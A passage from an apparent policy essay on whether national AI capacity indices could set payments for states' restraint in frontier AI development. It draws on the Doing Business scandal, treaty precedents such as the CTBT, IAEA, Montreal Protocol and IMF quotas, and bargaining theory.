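Governments would find it hard to lie about most of today's indicators, because compilers take them from databases of publications, patents and investments that no single government controls. WITSA, however, also accepts data from national ministries, regulators and statistical offices. The figures most useful for estimating frontier odds, such as how many advanced chips one developer can use together, are often known only to the developer and perhaps its government. An index that replaced patents and degree programmes with data on chips would measure capacity better, but would rely more on what the scored states reported.

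A state may be able to improve its ranking without lying. Stanford fills gaps in its data with the median, so a state can replace an embarrassing figure with a typical one by withholding it.

There is little direct evidence of governments falsifying data for AI rankings. The closest parallel is a suspicion about Azerbaijan's data in the Doing Business report, which became part of a larger scandal over pressure on the report's publisher.

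### The Doing Business affair

In June 2020, members of the Doing Business team reported to their managers that someone had improperly changed data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The World Bank paused the report and later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for the firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021).

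China's case came first. It had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and senior Chinese officials repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that this did not reflect their reforms. In October 2017 the draft of the next edition put China 85th. The Bank was then trying to persuade its member states, China among them, to give it more capital. Aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team how to improve China's position, and the staff tried three methods:

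1. They added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons.
2. They considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of a weighted average. But this would have raised other countries with two cities in the data as well.
3. They looked for individual data points that were open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes.

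The third method worked, raising China's score by nearly a point, enough to gain seven places and return it to 78th. One of the changes gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. A team leader told the investigators that this change was ideal because experts disagreed about the law's effect and no other country had such a law, so no other score would move. Each change was just about defensible by itself, so an outsider checking the published report would have struggled to spot what had happened.

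According to Machen and colleagues, Georgieva and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, pressed the team to make these changes. Djankov denied any role in revising the report. Georgieva, who headed the IMF by the time the findings came out, rejected the investigators' account of her role in a statement quoted in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The IMF's board looked into the matter and kept her in the post. The investigators found no proof that Kim ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of wrongdoing. The changes happened even though no payment to China depended on its rank, because the Bank wanted something from China and knew that China cared about its rank.

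In the 2020 edition, the changes affected a different list, which ranked the countries that had improved most. Jordan was first in the draft and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. A staff member went to Jordan to check its reforms and reported that the data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It added a point for legal rights and reduced the estimated time firms spend on value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax system, so the team changed the Emirates' figure to match, which did not affect their rank.

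Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that Doing Business measured. The investigators thought the changes were probably meant to reward the country for its importance to the Bank, which came partly from these contracts. Ranking first would have made the advice look effective.

Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of indirectly misreporting data by influencing the private-sector experts who supplied it. The team checked the country's reforms and confirmed most of them, but left out three on Djankov's instructions. This cut Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and removed the country from the list of top improvers. Djankov also brought forward a change in method after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The change lowered many other countries' scores too. He defended both decisions by saying they made the report more accurate. Staff said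 the decisions broke the Bank's practice, but could not point to a written rule against them.

The World Bank (2021) ended its Doing Business series on September 16, 2021, saying that trust in its research was vital. Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already expressed deep concern about how easily people could manipulate country rankings.

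### What the World Bank changed

The Bank launched a successor, Business Ready (B-READY), in October 2024. Lawder (2024), in *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, reports that B-READY keeps data collection separate from the rest of the Bank, protects whistleblowers, and publishes all its data with software for reproducing the results. According to the World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), the scores come from surveys of firms and from questionnaires that three to five private-sector experts each complete. Governments can fill in the same questionnaires, but the team uses their answers only as a check. If a government's answers differ from the experts', the team asks the experts to look again and uses their final answers. The World Bank's *Subnational B-READY Manual and Guide* (2025) adds that in the global edition only the contributors can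 change what they submitted.

This last rule would have prevented most of what happened to China's score in 2017, if staff had obeyed it. The rules do less about the problem Djankov suspected in Azerbaijan, because a government that wants to influence the result needs to pressure only a handful of experts. They also do not fully separate measurement from other work, because the manual allows staff on the subnational project, which compares cities and regions, to take assignments elsewhere in the Bank if their manager approves.

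The Bank also tried to make ranks less important. The director in charge told Lawder that the report does not use the word "rank", but governments can still work out where they place. In January 2026 a Philippine official welcomed the country's place as 53rd out of 101 (The Manila Times, *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report*, 2026).

Nobody yet knows whether these safeguards would hold under heavy pressure. The first edition covered 50 economies and left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Publishing everything would also be much harder for an AI index that measured frontier capacity properly, since companies guard details of their clusters and training runs, and governments may classify them.

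### A publisher that sells advice

WITSA has a commercial interest similar to the World Bank's. It offers the economies it scores a four-tier improvement programme. The lowest tier is free to members and includes a scorecard. Higher tiers offer a briefing and a full report with comparisons to other economies, and the top tier offers advice, a national action plan and the chance to host summits. The chair of WITSA's policy committee says the committee is committed to embedding the index in the criteria for development lending and in the work of the G20 and the African Union.

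If a WITSA score helped determine a government's access to loans, that government could pay WITSA for advice on raising it. Nothing suggests that WITSA has adjusted a score for a client. But Machen and colleagues warned that the World Bank's paid advice could look like a pay-to-play scheme and that it gave the Bank a reason to want its clients to rise, even after the Bank stopped the team that compiled the ranking from advising on its own indicators. Any publisher that sells to the countries it scores would face the same problems.

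WITSA has safeguards that make secret changes harder than they were at Doing Business. It publishes its method, names a source for every indicator and marks every figure it has estimated. It froze the data on August 14, 2026, and a panel of 22 outside experts without ties to AI vendors approved the indicators and weights before WITSA calculated the scores. It also uses one published formula to set each economy's targets for improvement. Any economy can formally challenge a figure, although WITSA's own secretariat decides the challenges.

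Letting governments challenge their own figures can bias scores upward. Suppose the data contain 20 errors that each lower some country's score by a point, and 20 that each raise one by a point. Governments will report the first 20 but not the others, so the review leaves fewer errors, but all of them inflate scores. A treaty could reduce this bias by letting each party challenge the others' figures as well as its own.

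### Which way a state would push

So far nearly every government has wanted to look strong, because a high rank attracts investors and flatters ministers. In a restraint bargain, the direction would depend on what the score was used for:

gain from one extra point = extra payment − extra cost of obligations

Suppose a treaty pays a state $20 million a year for each index point, while inspections and limits on its data centres cost it $5 million a year per point. The state gains $15 million a year from each added point, so it will publish strategies, register every supercomputer and announce large investments. If the inspections and limits cost $30 million per point instead, the state loses $10 million a year on each one, so it will leave machines off public lists, rent computing power abroad and describe its best laboratory as a university project.

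Setting the two amounts equal would remove the incentive to cheat in either direction. But a state with 40 points would then end up no better off than one with 10, even though it might be giving up a far more valuable option. Reducing the incentive to cheat therefore also reduces how much the treaty compensates states for restraint.

The other parties would push the opposite way. A government that pays for restraint wants the recipient to look weak when the payment is set and strong when inspections are planned. Each side therefore has a useful incentive to expose the other's exaggerations, but the publisher would face pressure from both. A state also knows more about its own capacity than the other parties do. Physical checks protect better against states that pretend to be strong than against those that pretend to be weak, because a state cannot show inspectors 50,000 chips it does not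 have but may well be able to hide 50,000 that it does.

The leading states would probably have more reason to look weak, because they would face the heaviest inspections and might also have to pay. States with low but real odds would have more reason to look strong. There are exceptions on both sides. For example, a leader holding out for concessions would want to emphasise its strength. Pretending to be weak also has drawbacks outside the treaty. Saudi Arabia's communications ministry (MCIT) advertises the country's place among the world's top ten for private AI investment in *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026). It would be awkward for the country to tell inspectors a few months later that it had little AI capacity.

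Using only indicators that are expensive to move would prevent most cheap manipulation, but it could create a worse problem by encouraging states to build real capacity. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of a success worth $100 billion, so its price, calculated as odds times value, is $1 billion. If it spends $1 billion on chips and researchers and this raises its odds to 3%, the price rises to $3 billion. The state has made a $1 billion profit on a programme it may never have wanted for its own sake. Its score is accurate, because it really has moved closer to the frontier, and the world has one more serious contender if the agreement collapses.

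One remedy is to base payments on data from before the negotiations began, so that states can't raise their payments by building more once talks start. This would work best if the agreement came as a surprise, because states that expect a deal in a few years can start building now. A state that accepts a fixed payment can also expand later in the hope of a better one at the next review, and data on AI go out of date quickly.

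A treaty could deter some lies by using the same declaration for payments and inspections. A state that claimed 50,000 chips to get a higher payment would then have to show inspectors 50,000 chips and accept limits on all of them. This only helps for things that inspectors can count, and a state would still have to decide whether the extra payment for declaring its last few thousand chips justified the added inspections and limits.

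## How treaties have put numbers on national capacity

States can agree to use a number without believing it is accurate, as long as they would all rather use it than reopen the argument. Governments have looked for such numbers to measure one another's technical and economic capacity since the 1950s. They have sometimes departed from the results of a measure they had agreed on, or agreed on the results first and then looked for a measure that would produce them.

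### Board seats for the "most advanced"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had a use for a capacity index since its founding in 1957. Its Statute reserves seats on its Board of Governors for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The outgoing Board now fills 13 of the 35 seats this way each year. Ten go to the most advanced members worldwide. The IAEA divides the world into eight regions, and the other three seats go to the most advanced member in each region that has none of the ten. The Statute does not define "advanced", and nobody publishes a score.

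The IAEA's Board of Governors designates nearly the same countries every time and announces them in a short notice, such as *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025). Argentina was on the lists for 2019 and 2022, and Brazil on those for 2024 and 2025. Another seat went to Belgium in 2019, Switzerland in 2022, Belgium again in 2024 and the Netherlands in 2025. Belgium's nuclear industry is unlikely to have fallen behind the Dutch one in a year, so these countries are presumably taking turns. South Korea runs more than 20 power reactors and built those in the United Arab Emirates, but it is on none of the four lists. Australia has never had a nuclear power station but is on all of them because it holds the seat for South East Asia and the Pacific.

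Members have tried repeatedly to replace this arrangement with a proper measure. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the attempts through the IAEA's archives. In 1982 Spain proposed giving the seats to the countries with the most nuclear generating capacity, based on IAEA-verified figures. The measure was simple, but the plan would also have enlarged the Board to about 43 members. Most developing countries ignored it and kept pressing for more elected seats. In 1988 a working group modelled six ways of allocating seats, including by population, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was sufficient.

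In 1995 the Philippines suggested 13 criteria for designating members and said a points system might follow. It left out the ability to make nuclear weapons because the IAEA promotes peaceful uses. According to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), delegations could not agree on any of the suggested criteria and decided to keep designating members in alphabetical order, which avoids ranking them by how advanced they are. Mayhew found that 1957 was the only year in which the Board stated which members held the worldwide seats and which held the regional ones.

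A group of government experts got further over the next two years. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces the group's list of seven criteria and dozens of indicators, many of which resemble those in AI indices. They include the number of reactors, generating capacity in total and per head, research spending as a share of national income, researchers with doctorates, and patents. The experts marked which indicators they could count, which they could answer with a yes or no, and which they could hardly assess. The criteria had fair support, but the group could not agree on the weights. The Board's chairman doubted that such agreement was necessary or even possible, and proposed using the list as non-binding guidelines. That proposal was part of a larger package, which failed, and nobody has made a comparable attempt since.

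Stanford's index team also had to choose weights, and took the median of four colleagues' opinions. The IAEA's members could not do that so easily, because each could work out how a given set of weights would affect its own seat.

Adding China was much easier. When it joined the IAEA in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to create another designated seat. China clearly qualified without the need for an indicator, and no sitting member lost its place. A much larger expansion of the Board that members adopted in 1999 is still not in force. By 2025 only 68 of the required 120 states had accepted it, and the requirement rises as the IAEA gains members.

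The phrase "most advanced" is vague, but it gives the Board a criterion to cite when it designates members. At the June 2026 meeting, the European Union called it unacceptable that Russia, a designated member, was violating another member's territorial integrity, but it still took note of the new designations and acknowledged their basis in the Statute (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 8*, 2026).

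### Forty-four names in a treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, but it can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. Its drafters derived the names from a formula. A state is on the list if it

- belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, on June 18, 1996,
- took part in the forum's 1996 session, and
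- appeared in the IAEA's published table of power reactors from April 1996 or its table of research reactors from December 1995.

The drafters chose criteria that would produce the states they wanted. *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, an article-by-article analysis, explains that several governments insisted on including all five recognised nuclear powers and the three "threshold" states (India, Israel and Pakistan). Others would not accept a list that looked arbitrary or named only those eight. The Conference had admitted Israel the day before the cutoff, so the membership test captured all eight. The reactor tables gave the list a reasonable link to the treaty's subject. The requirement to take part in the 1996 session was meant to exclude Yugoslavia, whose legal status was in dispute.

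The IAEA's tables were a good source because the agency already published them for other purposes and reactors are hard to hide. The treaty also cites particular editions, so later revisions cannot change the list, and naming the states in the text left nothing to dispute. But the list is a poor measure of which states could test a weapon. Slovakia and the Czech Republic both had nuclear power stations, but only Slovakia is on the list, because the Czech Republic was not a member of the Conference. The United Arab Emirates, which now has four power reactors, is not on it either.

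The larger drawback is that each of the 44 can block the treaty alone. Bangladesh and Peru, which have both ratified, received the same power to do so as the United States. The U.S. State Department's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012) counted 157 ratifications, including 36 among the 44. The total has since risen to 178, but the count among the 44 has fallen to 35, according to the OECD-NEA's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. It fell because Russia, which ratified in 2000, revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports. The US Senate had voted the treaty down by 51 to 48 in 1999. China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not ratified either. Ratifying states hold regular conferences to encourage the others, and a draft declaration for the 2025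 conference, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published, noted no tangible progress since 2023 among the nuclear powers that have not ratified.

The list is not to blame for all of this. Without a veto, some nuclear powers might never have signed, and a test ban in force without the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan would bind few of the states able to test. The treaty's preparatory commission has built its verification network even though the treaty is not in force. But the drafters could have chosen a rule that was harder to block. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. No state with less than a third of consumption could block it alone, and it entered into force within 16 months of its signing.

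### A limit per head

The Montreal Protocol also has a capacity threshold for giving states easier terms. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay its first cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the original controlled substances, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons. The country had to be under this limit when the Protocol entered into force for it or at some point before January 1, 1999, and could not exceed the limit afterwards.

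The measure is expressed as weight per person, but it is a weighted composite. Under the Protocol's rules, a country multiplies the amount of each substance by its ozone-depleting potential and adds the results. A kilogram of CFC-11 counts as one, and a kilogram of halon-1301 counts as ten. These weights caused far less trouble than the IAEA's because they have a physical meaning. If a country uses one kilogram less of the halon and ten more of the CFC, the damage to the ozone layer is about the same, so it is correct to let one offset the other, whereas no such exchange rate exists between AI patents and chips.

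Each party to the Montreal Protocol reports its own consumption, calculated as production plus imports minus exports. This makes lying somewhat harder, because one country's exports should show up as another's imports. A party that breaks its limits faces a non-compliance procedure, but if a developing country notifies the other parties that it cannot comply because it has not received enough money or technology, the procedure is suspended until the parties have met to decide what to do. The Protocol's fund pays developing countries the agreed extra costs of switching to other substances. States therefore receive money for restraint, but the amount depends on what the switch costs them, and nobody has to estimate what they would otherwise have achieved.

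The threshold gave developing countries an incentive to raise their consumption early, a flaw that would matter for AI too. For the original substances, a country's baseline for later cuts was its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever was lower, and countries knew this years in advance. A country of 10 million people that used 0.1 kilograms per head would get a baseline of 1,000 tonnes. If it tripled its consumption before 1995, it could get a baseline of 3,000 tonnes. The 0.3-kilogram cap limited the incentive but didn't remove it.

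Politics mattered mostly in deciding which countries counted as "developing", a term the Protocol does not define, so the parties had to settle that separately. They have also revised the terms several times. Under the easier terms for hydrofluorocarbons, which the parties added later, one group of developing countries has to freeze consumption from 2024 and the other from 2028. The two groups have baselines from different years, and neither baseline uses the per-head limit. China still counts as a developing country under the Protocol, although its chemical industry has grown enormously since the 1990s.

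### Four variables at the IMF

Of all these measures, the one most like an AI index belongs to the IMF. Each member has a quota, which largely determines how much money it provides, how many votes it has and how much it can borrow. The IMF guides its decisions on quotas with a formula that dates from 2008. *How member countries' quotas are determined* (2012) gives the variables and weights, to which the full formula adds an exponent:

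calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's share of the world total, and the IMF rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The GDP variable gives 60% of the weight to GDP at market exchange rates and 40% to GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Openness measures payments to and from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much a country's foreign income and capital flows fluctuate, as a rough sign of how much it might need to borrow.

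The exponent, which the IMF calls a compression factor, helps small members. If one country's weighted average is 1,000 times another's, raising both to the power of 0.95 reduces the ratio to about 708. The specific value of 0.95 has no basis in economic theory.

In 2000 a group of outside experts recommended a simpler formula that gave two thirds of the weight to GDP and one third to variability, as a later IMF staff paper explains. By 2003 the IMF's directors agreed that they wanted something simpler than the five formulas then in use, but IMF staff recorded broad support for as many as four variables, including openness and reserves. The formula that members eventually negotiated is therefore more complicated than the experts' version. Extra variables can make agreement easier, since a trading economy gains from counting openness and a country with large reserves gains from counting reserves.

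IMF staff calculate the shares from official statistics, and even a technical revision can move them. In 2014, new price surveys raised the share of emerging and developing countries in world GDP at purchasing power parity from 52.8% to 58.1%, according to the IMF. That measure has a 20% weight in the formula (40% of 50%), so the revision added about one percentage point to these countries' combined calculated share before compression. This was about half of the 2.1-point rise in their calculated share that year, to 47.4%.

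The IMF then departs from the formula when it sets quotas. One of its papers says that formulas have played an "important but relatively limited role", that many developing countries have larger quotas than the formula gives them, and that members are reluctant to accept declines. China's actual share is about 6.4%, roughly half the share the formula has given it in recent years. A member's quota cannot change without its consent, and any change needs 85% of the votes. The United States has more than 15%, so it can veto any change, including one that would end its veto power.

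Members also set aside the formula's results when these contradict what they have already decided. In the negotiations that led to the 2010 reform, they wanted to move at least five percentage points of quota share to fast-growing emerging economies and to protect the poorest countries. A Brookings paper pointed out that the G7, seven of the richest economies, was under-represented by 2.35 points under the formula. Without compression, the formula also implied a cut of 2.16 points for the 71 poorest members. The paper concluded that negotiators would have to abandon the formula. They kept it, but agreed on a shift of more than six points and protected the poorest members with a special rule.

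The IMF's *Quota Formula* simulates alternatives such as dropping variability or compressing the shares further, so governments can see how each would affect them before choosing, but this has not settled the matter. The next review ended in 2020 without a quota increase, and in 2023 members approved a 50% increase in proportion to existing quotas, which leaves every member's share unchanged.

### The OECD's AI index

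Governments appear to have been more involved in the OECD's AI index than in any other. The aims listed on the project's page, *AI Index*, include an authoritative index with a "government-endorsed methodology", coverage of as many countries as possible, and results in time for a 2024 review of the OECD's AI principles. Soumitra Dutta of Oxford's Saïd Business School and Yoav Evenstein of the company Axitrack.AI chaired the expert group. The group included experts from the OECD's working parties on AI governance and on measuring the digital economy, as well as outside researchers. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, paid for part of the work.

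The OECD published the technical paper on February 19, 2026, after the 2024 review. It describes 28 indicators. The acknowledgements in OECD (2026) list contributors from Brazil and Saudi Arabia, which the index does not cover because they are not OECD members.

The index has only partly met the aim of government endorsement. Delegates discussed drafts of the paper in the working party on AI governance and in the Digital Policy Committee above it, which is more scrutiny than governments have given any private index. But the OECD published the paper under the responsibility of its Secretary-General, with the usual notice that its arguments do not necessarily reflect members' official views. Governments were consulted on the method but have not promised to abide by the results. Because the index measures how well countries follow the OECD's recommendations, it would suit an agreement on AI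 policy better than one on frontier development.

### What governments have accepted

The table compares the five measures.

| | Measure | Source of the data | Who settles disputes | Where politics entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA seats | "Most advanced", undefined | None required | The Board | Every year's choice |
| CTBT | 44 named states | IAEA reactor tables | Nobody, the list is fixed | The choice of criteria |
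| Montreal Protocol | Kilograms per head | Each party's own reports | Meetings of the parties | Who counts as developing, later schedules |
| IMF quotas | Weighted average of four variables | Official statistics, processed by staff | Members, in quota reviews | The formula and the final shares |
| OECD.AI Index | 28 indicators in five areas | OECD and outside sources | No binding procedure | Little so far, since no money depends on it |

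These cases only partly support the idea that states accept simple measures more readily than expert composites. Spain's proposal at the IAEA was simple but failed. The IMF's members chose a four-variable formula over a two-variable one, and the Montreal Protocol's calculation is less simple than it looks. Open negotiation seems to matter more than simplicity. The states that accepted the CTBT list and the IMF formula had helped to shape them and could see the results before agreeing, which also explains why politics is so visible in both. But open negotiation does not always produce agreement, since the IAEA's experts also negotiated openly and could not agree on weights.

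States accept a threshold more easily than a continuous score because fewer of them care about small errors. A country that used 0.05 kilograms of CFCs per head had no reason to argue if someone measured 0.06. Under the IMF formula, every revision changes every member's share, and one member can gain only if others lose. But states close to a threshold have a great deal to gain from a small change.

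Revision is a problem under every approach. The CTBT list cannot be adjusted as circumstances change. The IMF reviews its quotas at least every five years, but the same dispute recurs each time. The Montreal Protocol's parties handled revision best, probably because they could set new terms for each new group of substances without taking away what a country already had.

One strong counterexample is the World Bank's Country Policy and Institutional Assessment, an expert composite with a continuous score that has lasted for decades. Bank staff rate poor countries from 1 to 6 on 16 criteria, such as the quality of budgeting and of public administration. The ratings help to divide the large sums in the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Under the rules the fund adopted in 2017, a country's basic allocation rises with the cube of its overall performance rating, so a country with a 4 gets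 about 2.4 times as much as an otherwise identical country with a 3.

However, the governments that this expert composite scores did not have to agree to it. Donors negotiate the fund's rules, and a recipient that objects to its rating can only accept or refuse the money. An expert composite can therefore work when the payer is able to impose it. A state offered payment to limit its AI development has more bargaining power, because it can refuse the deal and keep developing AI.

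The UN's Multidimensional Vulnerability Index is a weaker counterexample. An expert panel built it from 26 indicators of how exposed developing countries are to shocks and how well they can withstand them. One aim was to help small island states whose incomes are too high to qualify for cheap loans argue for better terms. The General Assembly backed the index in August 2024 but left lenders free to ignore it. Governments may well support a composite index more readily when it isn't binding.

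### What the private AI indices have and lack

Private AI indices already have some of the features that helped these measures. Several publish their methods in detail, and they take most of their data from sources that no single government controls. They also predate any proposal to pay for restraint, as the IAEA's reactor tables predate the CTBT.

But governments had no part in choosing the AI indices' weights. Of the nine AI indices and reports that Portulans Institute compares, six come from universities, companies or non-profit organisations. The other three come from international bodies: the IMF, the European Commission's research centre, and a UN commission that works with a Chilean AI institute on an index for Latin America. The private publishers can also change their methods whenever they like. A treaty could guard against this by citing one edition, as the CTBT does, but AI capacity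 changes much faster than the number of countries with reactors. The private indices also have no neutral body to settle disputes, and even WITSA's formal challenges go to its own secretariat.

Governments could also easily cite a rival index. Chinese institutes already compile two, one of which ranks China first. Levy Yeyati proposes two more, including one that credits capacities specific to a country's circumstances. The reactor tables had no serious rival, and one would have been much harder to justify because the tables counted reactors.

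## Using an index to price restraint

The case for pricing restraint with a capacity index has four premises:

1. The price of a state's restraint should follow its frontier odds.
2. The index tracks those odds.
3. The parties will accept the index as an agreed input.
4. The index will stay accurate once payments depend on it.

The evidence on existing indices counts against three of these premises. Scores can rule out states with almost no chance of reaching the frontier, but they can't distinguish odds of 1% from 5%. Governments have mostly accepted treaty numbers that they helped to choose, and they had no part in choosing the weights of the private AI indices. If payments depended on scores, governments could profit by publishing strategy documents or building computing clusters they did not otherwise want. The premise about the price doesn't depend on any index, so it could fail even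 if negotiators knew every state's odds exactly.

### Equal odds, different prices

A price must lie between the least the seller will accept and the most the buyer will pay. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash derived a single outcome for such situations from a few general assumptions. If both sides care only about how much money they can expect on average, his solution gives each half of the total gain, so the price falls halfway between the two limits.

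Suppose two states, Tavia and Orrin, each have a 5% chance of a success worth $100 billion to them. Ignoring the cost of trying, each gives up an expected $5 billion by holding back. The leading power sees Tavia as an enemy whose success would do it $400 billion of damage, and Orrin as a friendly state whose success would do it $120 billion of damage. It would therefore pay up to $20 billion for Tavia's restraint and up to $6 billion for Orrin's. A price halfway between what the state gives up and the most the leading power would pay is $12.5 billion for Tavia and $5.5 billion for Orrin, although their odds are the same. If Orrin's success would do only $60 billion of damage, the leading power would offer at most $3 billion, which is less than Orrin would give up, so there would be no deal.

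The price also depends on what each side could do instead. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains that an alternative changes the price only if it is better for a party than the deal that party would otherwise get. If the payer could stop Tavia with export controls that cost $15 billion, Tavia could ignore the threat, because the payer would find it cheaper to pay Tavia $12.5 billion. If the controls cost $8 billion, Tavia could not get more than $8 billion.

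Recipients have alternatives too, such as the joint frontier project that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes for middle powers. Suppose four states each have a 1% chance of reaching the frontier alone but a 20% chance together, and success is worth $100 billion, which they would split equally if they worked together. The joint project raises the expected value of each state's alternative to restraint from $1 billion to $5 billion without changing its national capacity score.

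Patience matters as well. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and money loses some of its value to them with each round of delay. MIT's *Lecture 15* (2005) gives the share of the gain that goes to the side making the first offer:

share = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁ × d₂)

Here d₁ is what a dollar in the next round is worth now to the side that goes first, and d₂ is what it is worth to the other side. The payer and Tavia are dividing $15 billion, the difference between $5 billion and $20 billion. If both value next round's dollar at 95 cents and the payer goes first, the price is about $12.3 billion. If Tavia values it at only 90 cents, the price falls to $9.7 billion. If instead the payer values it at 90 cents and Tavia at 95, the price rises to $14.8 billion. Muthoo notes that poor countries are usually more eager to settle and so tend to get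 worse terms. A poor state could therefore expect less for its restraint than a rich one with the same odds.

Fear of the race can even reverse the direction of payment. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that each join an agreement only if it beats an open race, which is worth

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × (survival + share of control × value of control) − cost of racing.

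In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and full control is worth 4. The risk of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race and 10% if both pause, and racing costs each country 0.8 while pausing costs 0.2. Gan gives each country half of the control. If the stronger one has 60% instead and keeps that share under the agreement, it gains 1.62 from mutual restraint before monitoring costs, and the weaker one gains 1.38. Splitting the gain equally would require the stronger country to pay the weaker one 0.12, because the stronger country has more to lose in a catastrophe. Under odds × value, the stronger country would instead have the larger claim to compensation.

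Gan's numbers are illustrative, and no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Still, because Gan's leader keeps its advantage after signing, the example reverses the result of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, in which the laggard might have to make concessions. Which side must compensate the other therefore depends on what the agreement leaves each side with, which no measure of capacity can show.

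A state with almost no chance of reaching the frontier may also be worth paying, because it might host data centres for someone else's secret project or resell restricted chips. If its membership is worth $2 billion to the payer and inspections would cost the state $200 million, the halfway price is $1.1 billion, although odds × value gives roughly zero. A payer may also fear attempts that fail, since a reckless programme with low odds of success could be more dangerous than a careful one with better odds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another game-theoretic model of two states, includes the size of the lead partly because a laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap.

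### Odds as a floor

A defender of the premise can reply that a state's odds still determine the smallest payment it will accept. Tavia and Orrin both refuse anything under $5 billion, whatever the payer fears. An index could then supply that minimum, and the parties could negotiate any amount above it.

Other things also affect the minimum. The cost of an attempt and fear of a race lower it, and intrusive inspections raise it. It also depends on how other states would treat a state that refused. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposed International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If such restrictions cut Tavia's odds of reaching the frontier outside the agreement from 5% to 2%, its minimum would fall from $5 billion to $2 billion without any change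 in its capacity. The payer can therefore lower the odds that are meant to determine how much it pays.

The minimum is the best guide to the price when the payer has little to fear. It makes up $5 billion of Orrin's $5.5 billion price, but less than half of Tavia's $12.5 billion. For states with very low odds of reaching the frontier, the minimum is close to zero, and other factors account for nearly all of the price.

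A state must also believe that the payer will keep paying. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) argues that cash can fail because neither side can trust the other to keep the deal. If the laggard gets all the money at once, it can take it and resume the race. If it gets instalments, the leader will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat. A laggard that foresees this will refuse at the start. Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its technology instead, which keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader breaks the agreement. When the rewards of winning are high, their model avoids a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. They suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. This would not require an index score, but it would raise the laggard's odds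 of success outside the agreement.

### What a disagreement costs

The curves fitted earlier to Stanford's scores gave India odds of 9% or 0.05% (0.046% before rounding), depending only on how steep the curve was. If success is worth $100 billion, India's minimum is about $9 billion on the first curve and $46 million on the second.

This uncertainty need not prevent a deal. If both governments think the two curves equally likely, they will use the average, about 4.6%, which makes India's minimum $4.6 billion. If the payer expects $400 billion of damage from India's success, it would pay up to about $18 billion, so any price between those two figures would suit both. This assumes both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. A state that disliked risk would accept somewhat less than $4.6 billion to avoid the gamble.

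Disagreement about the average is more serious. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the example of two sides dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both feel certain of winning, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no division of $100 gives both sides that much.

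A restraint deal is possible only if

state's estimate of its odds × value of success ≤ payer's estimate × damage from success.

If the damage is four times the value, as with Tavia, a deal is possible as long as the state's estimate is no more than four times the payer's. If the state's estimate is 9% and the payer's is 4%, the state wants at least $9 billion and the payer would give up to $16 billion, so they can agree on a price. At 5% and 1%, they can't, because the state wants at least $5 billion and the payer would give at most $4 billion. At 9% and 0.05%, the state still wants at least $9 billion, but the payer's limit is about $185 million. A payer who fears more damage can therefore accept a larger disagreement, but not one as large as the fitted curves allow.

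Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so if they disagree, one side must be keeping information private. Analysts may also reason differently about a complicated world, which Fearon treats as a limit on their rationality. For AI, differences in reasoning seem at least as important as private information, because the same public scores can produce odds of both 9% and 0.05%.

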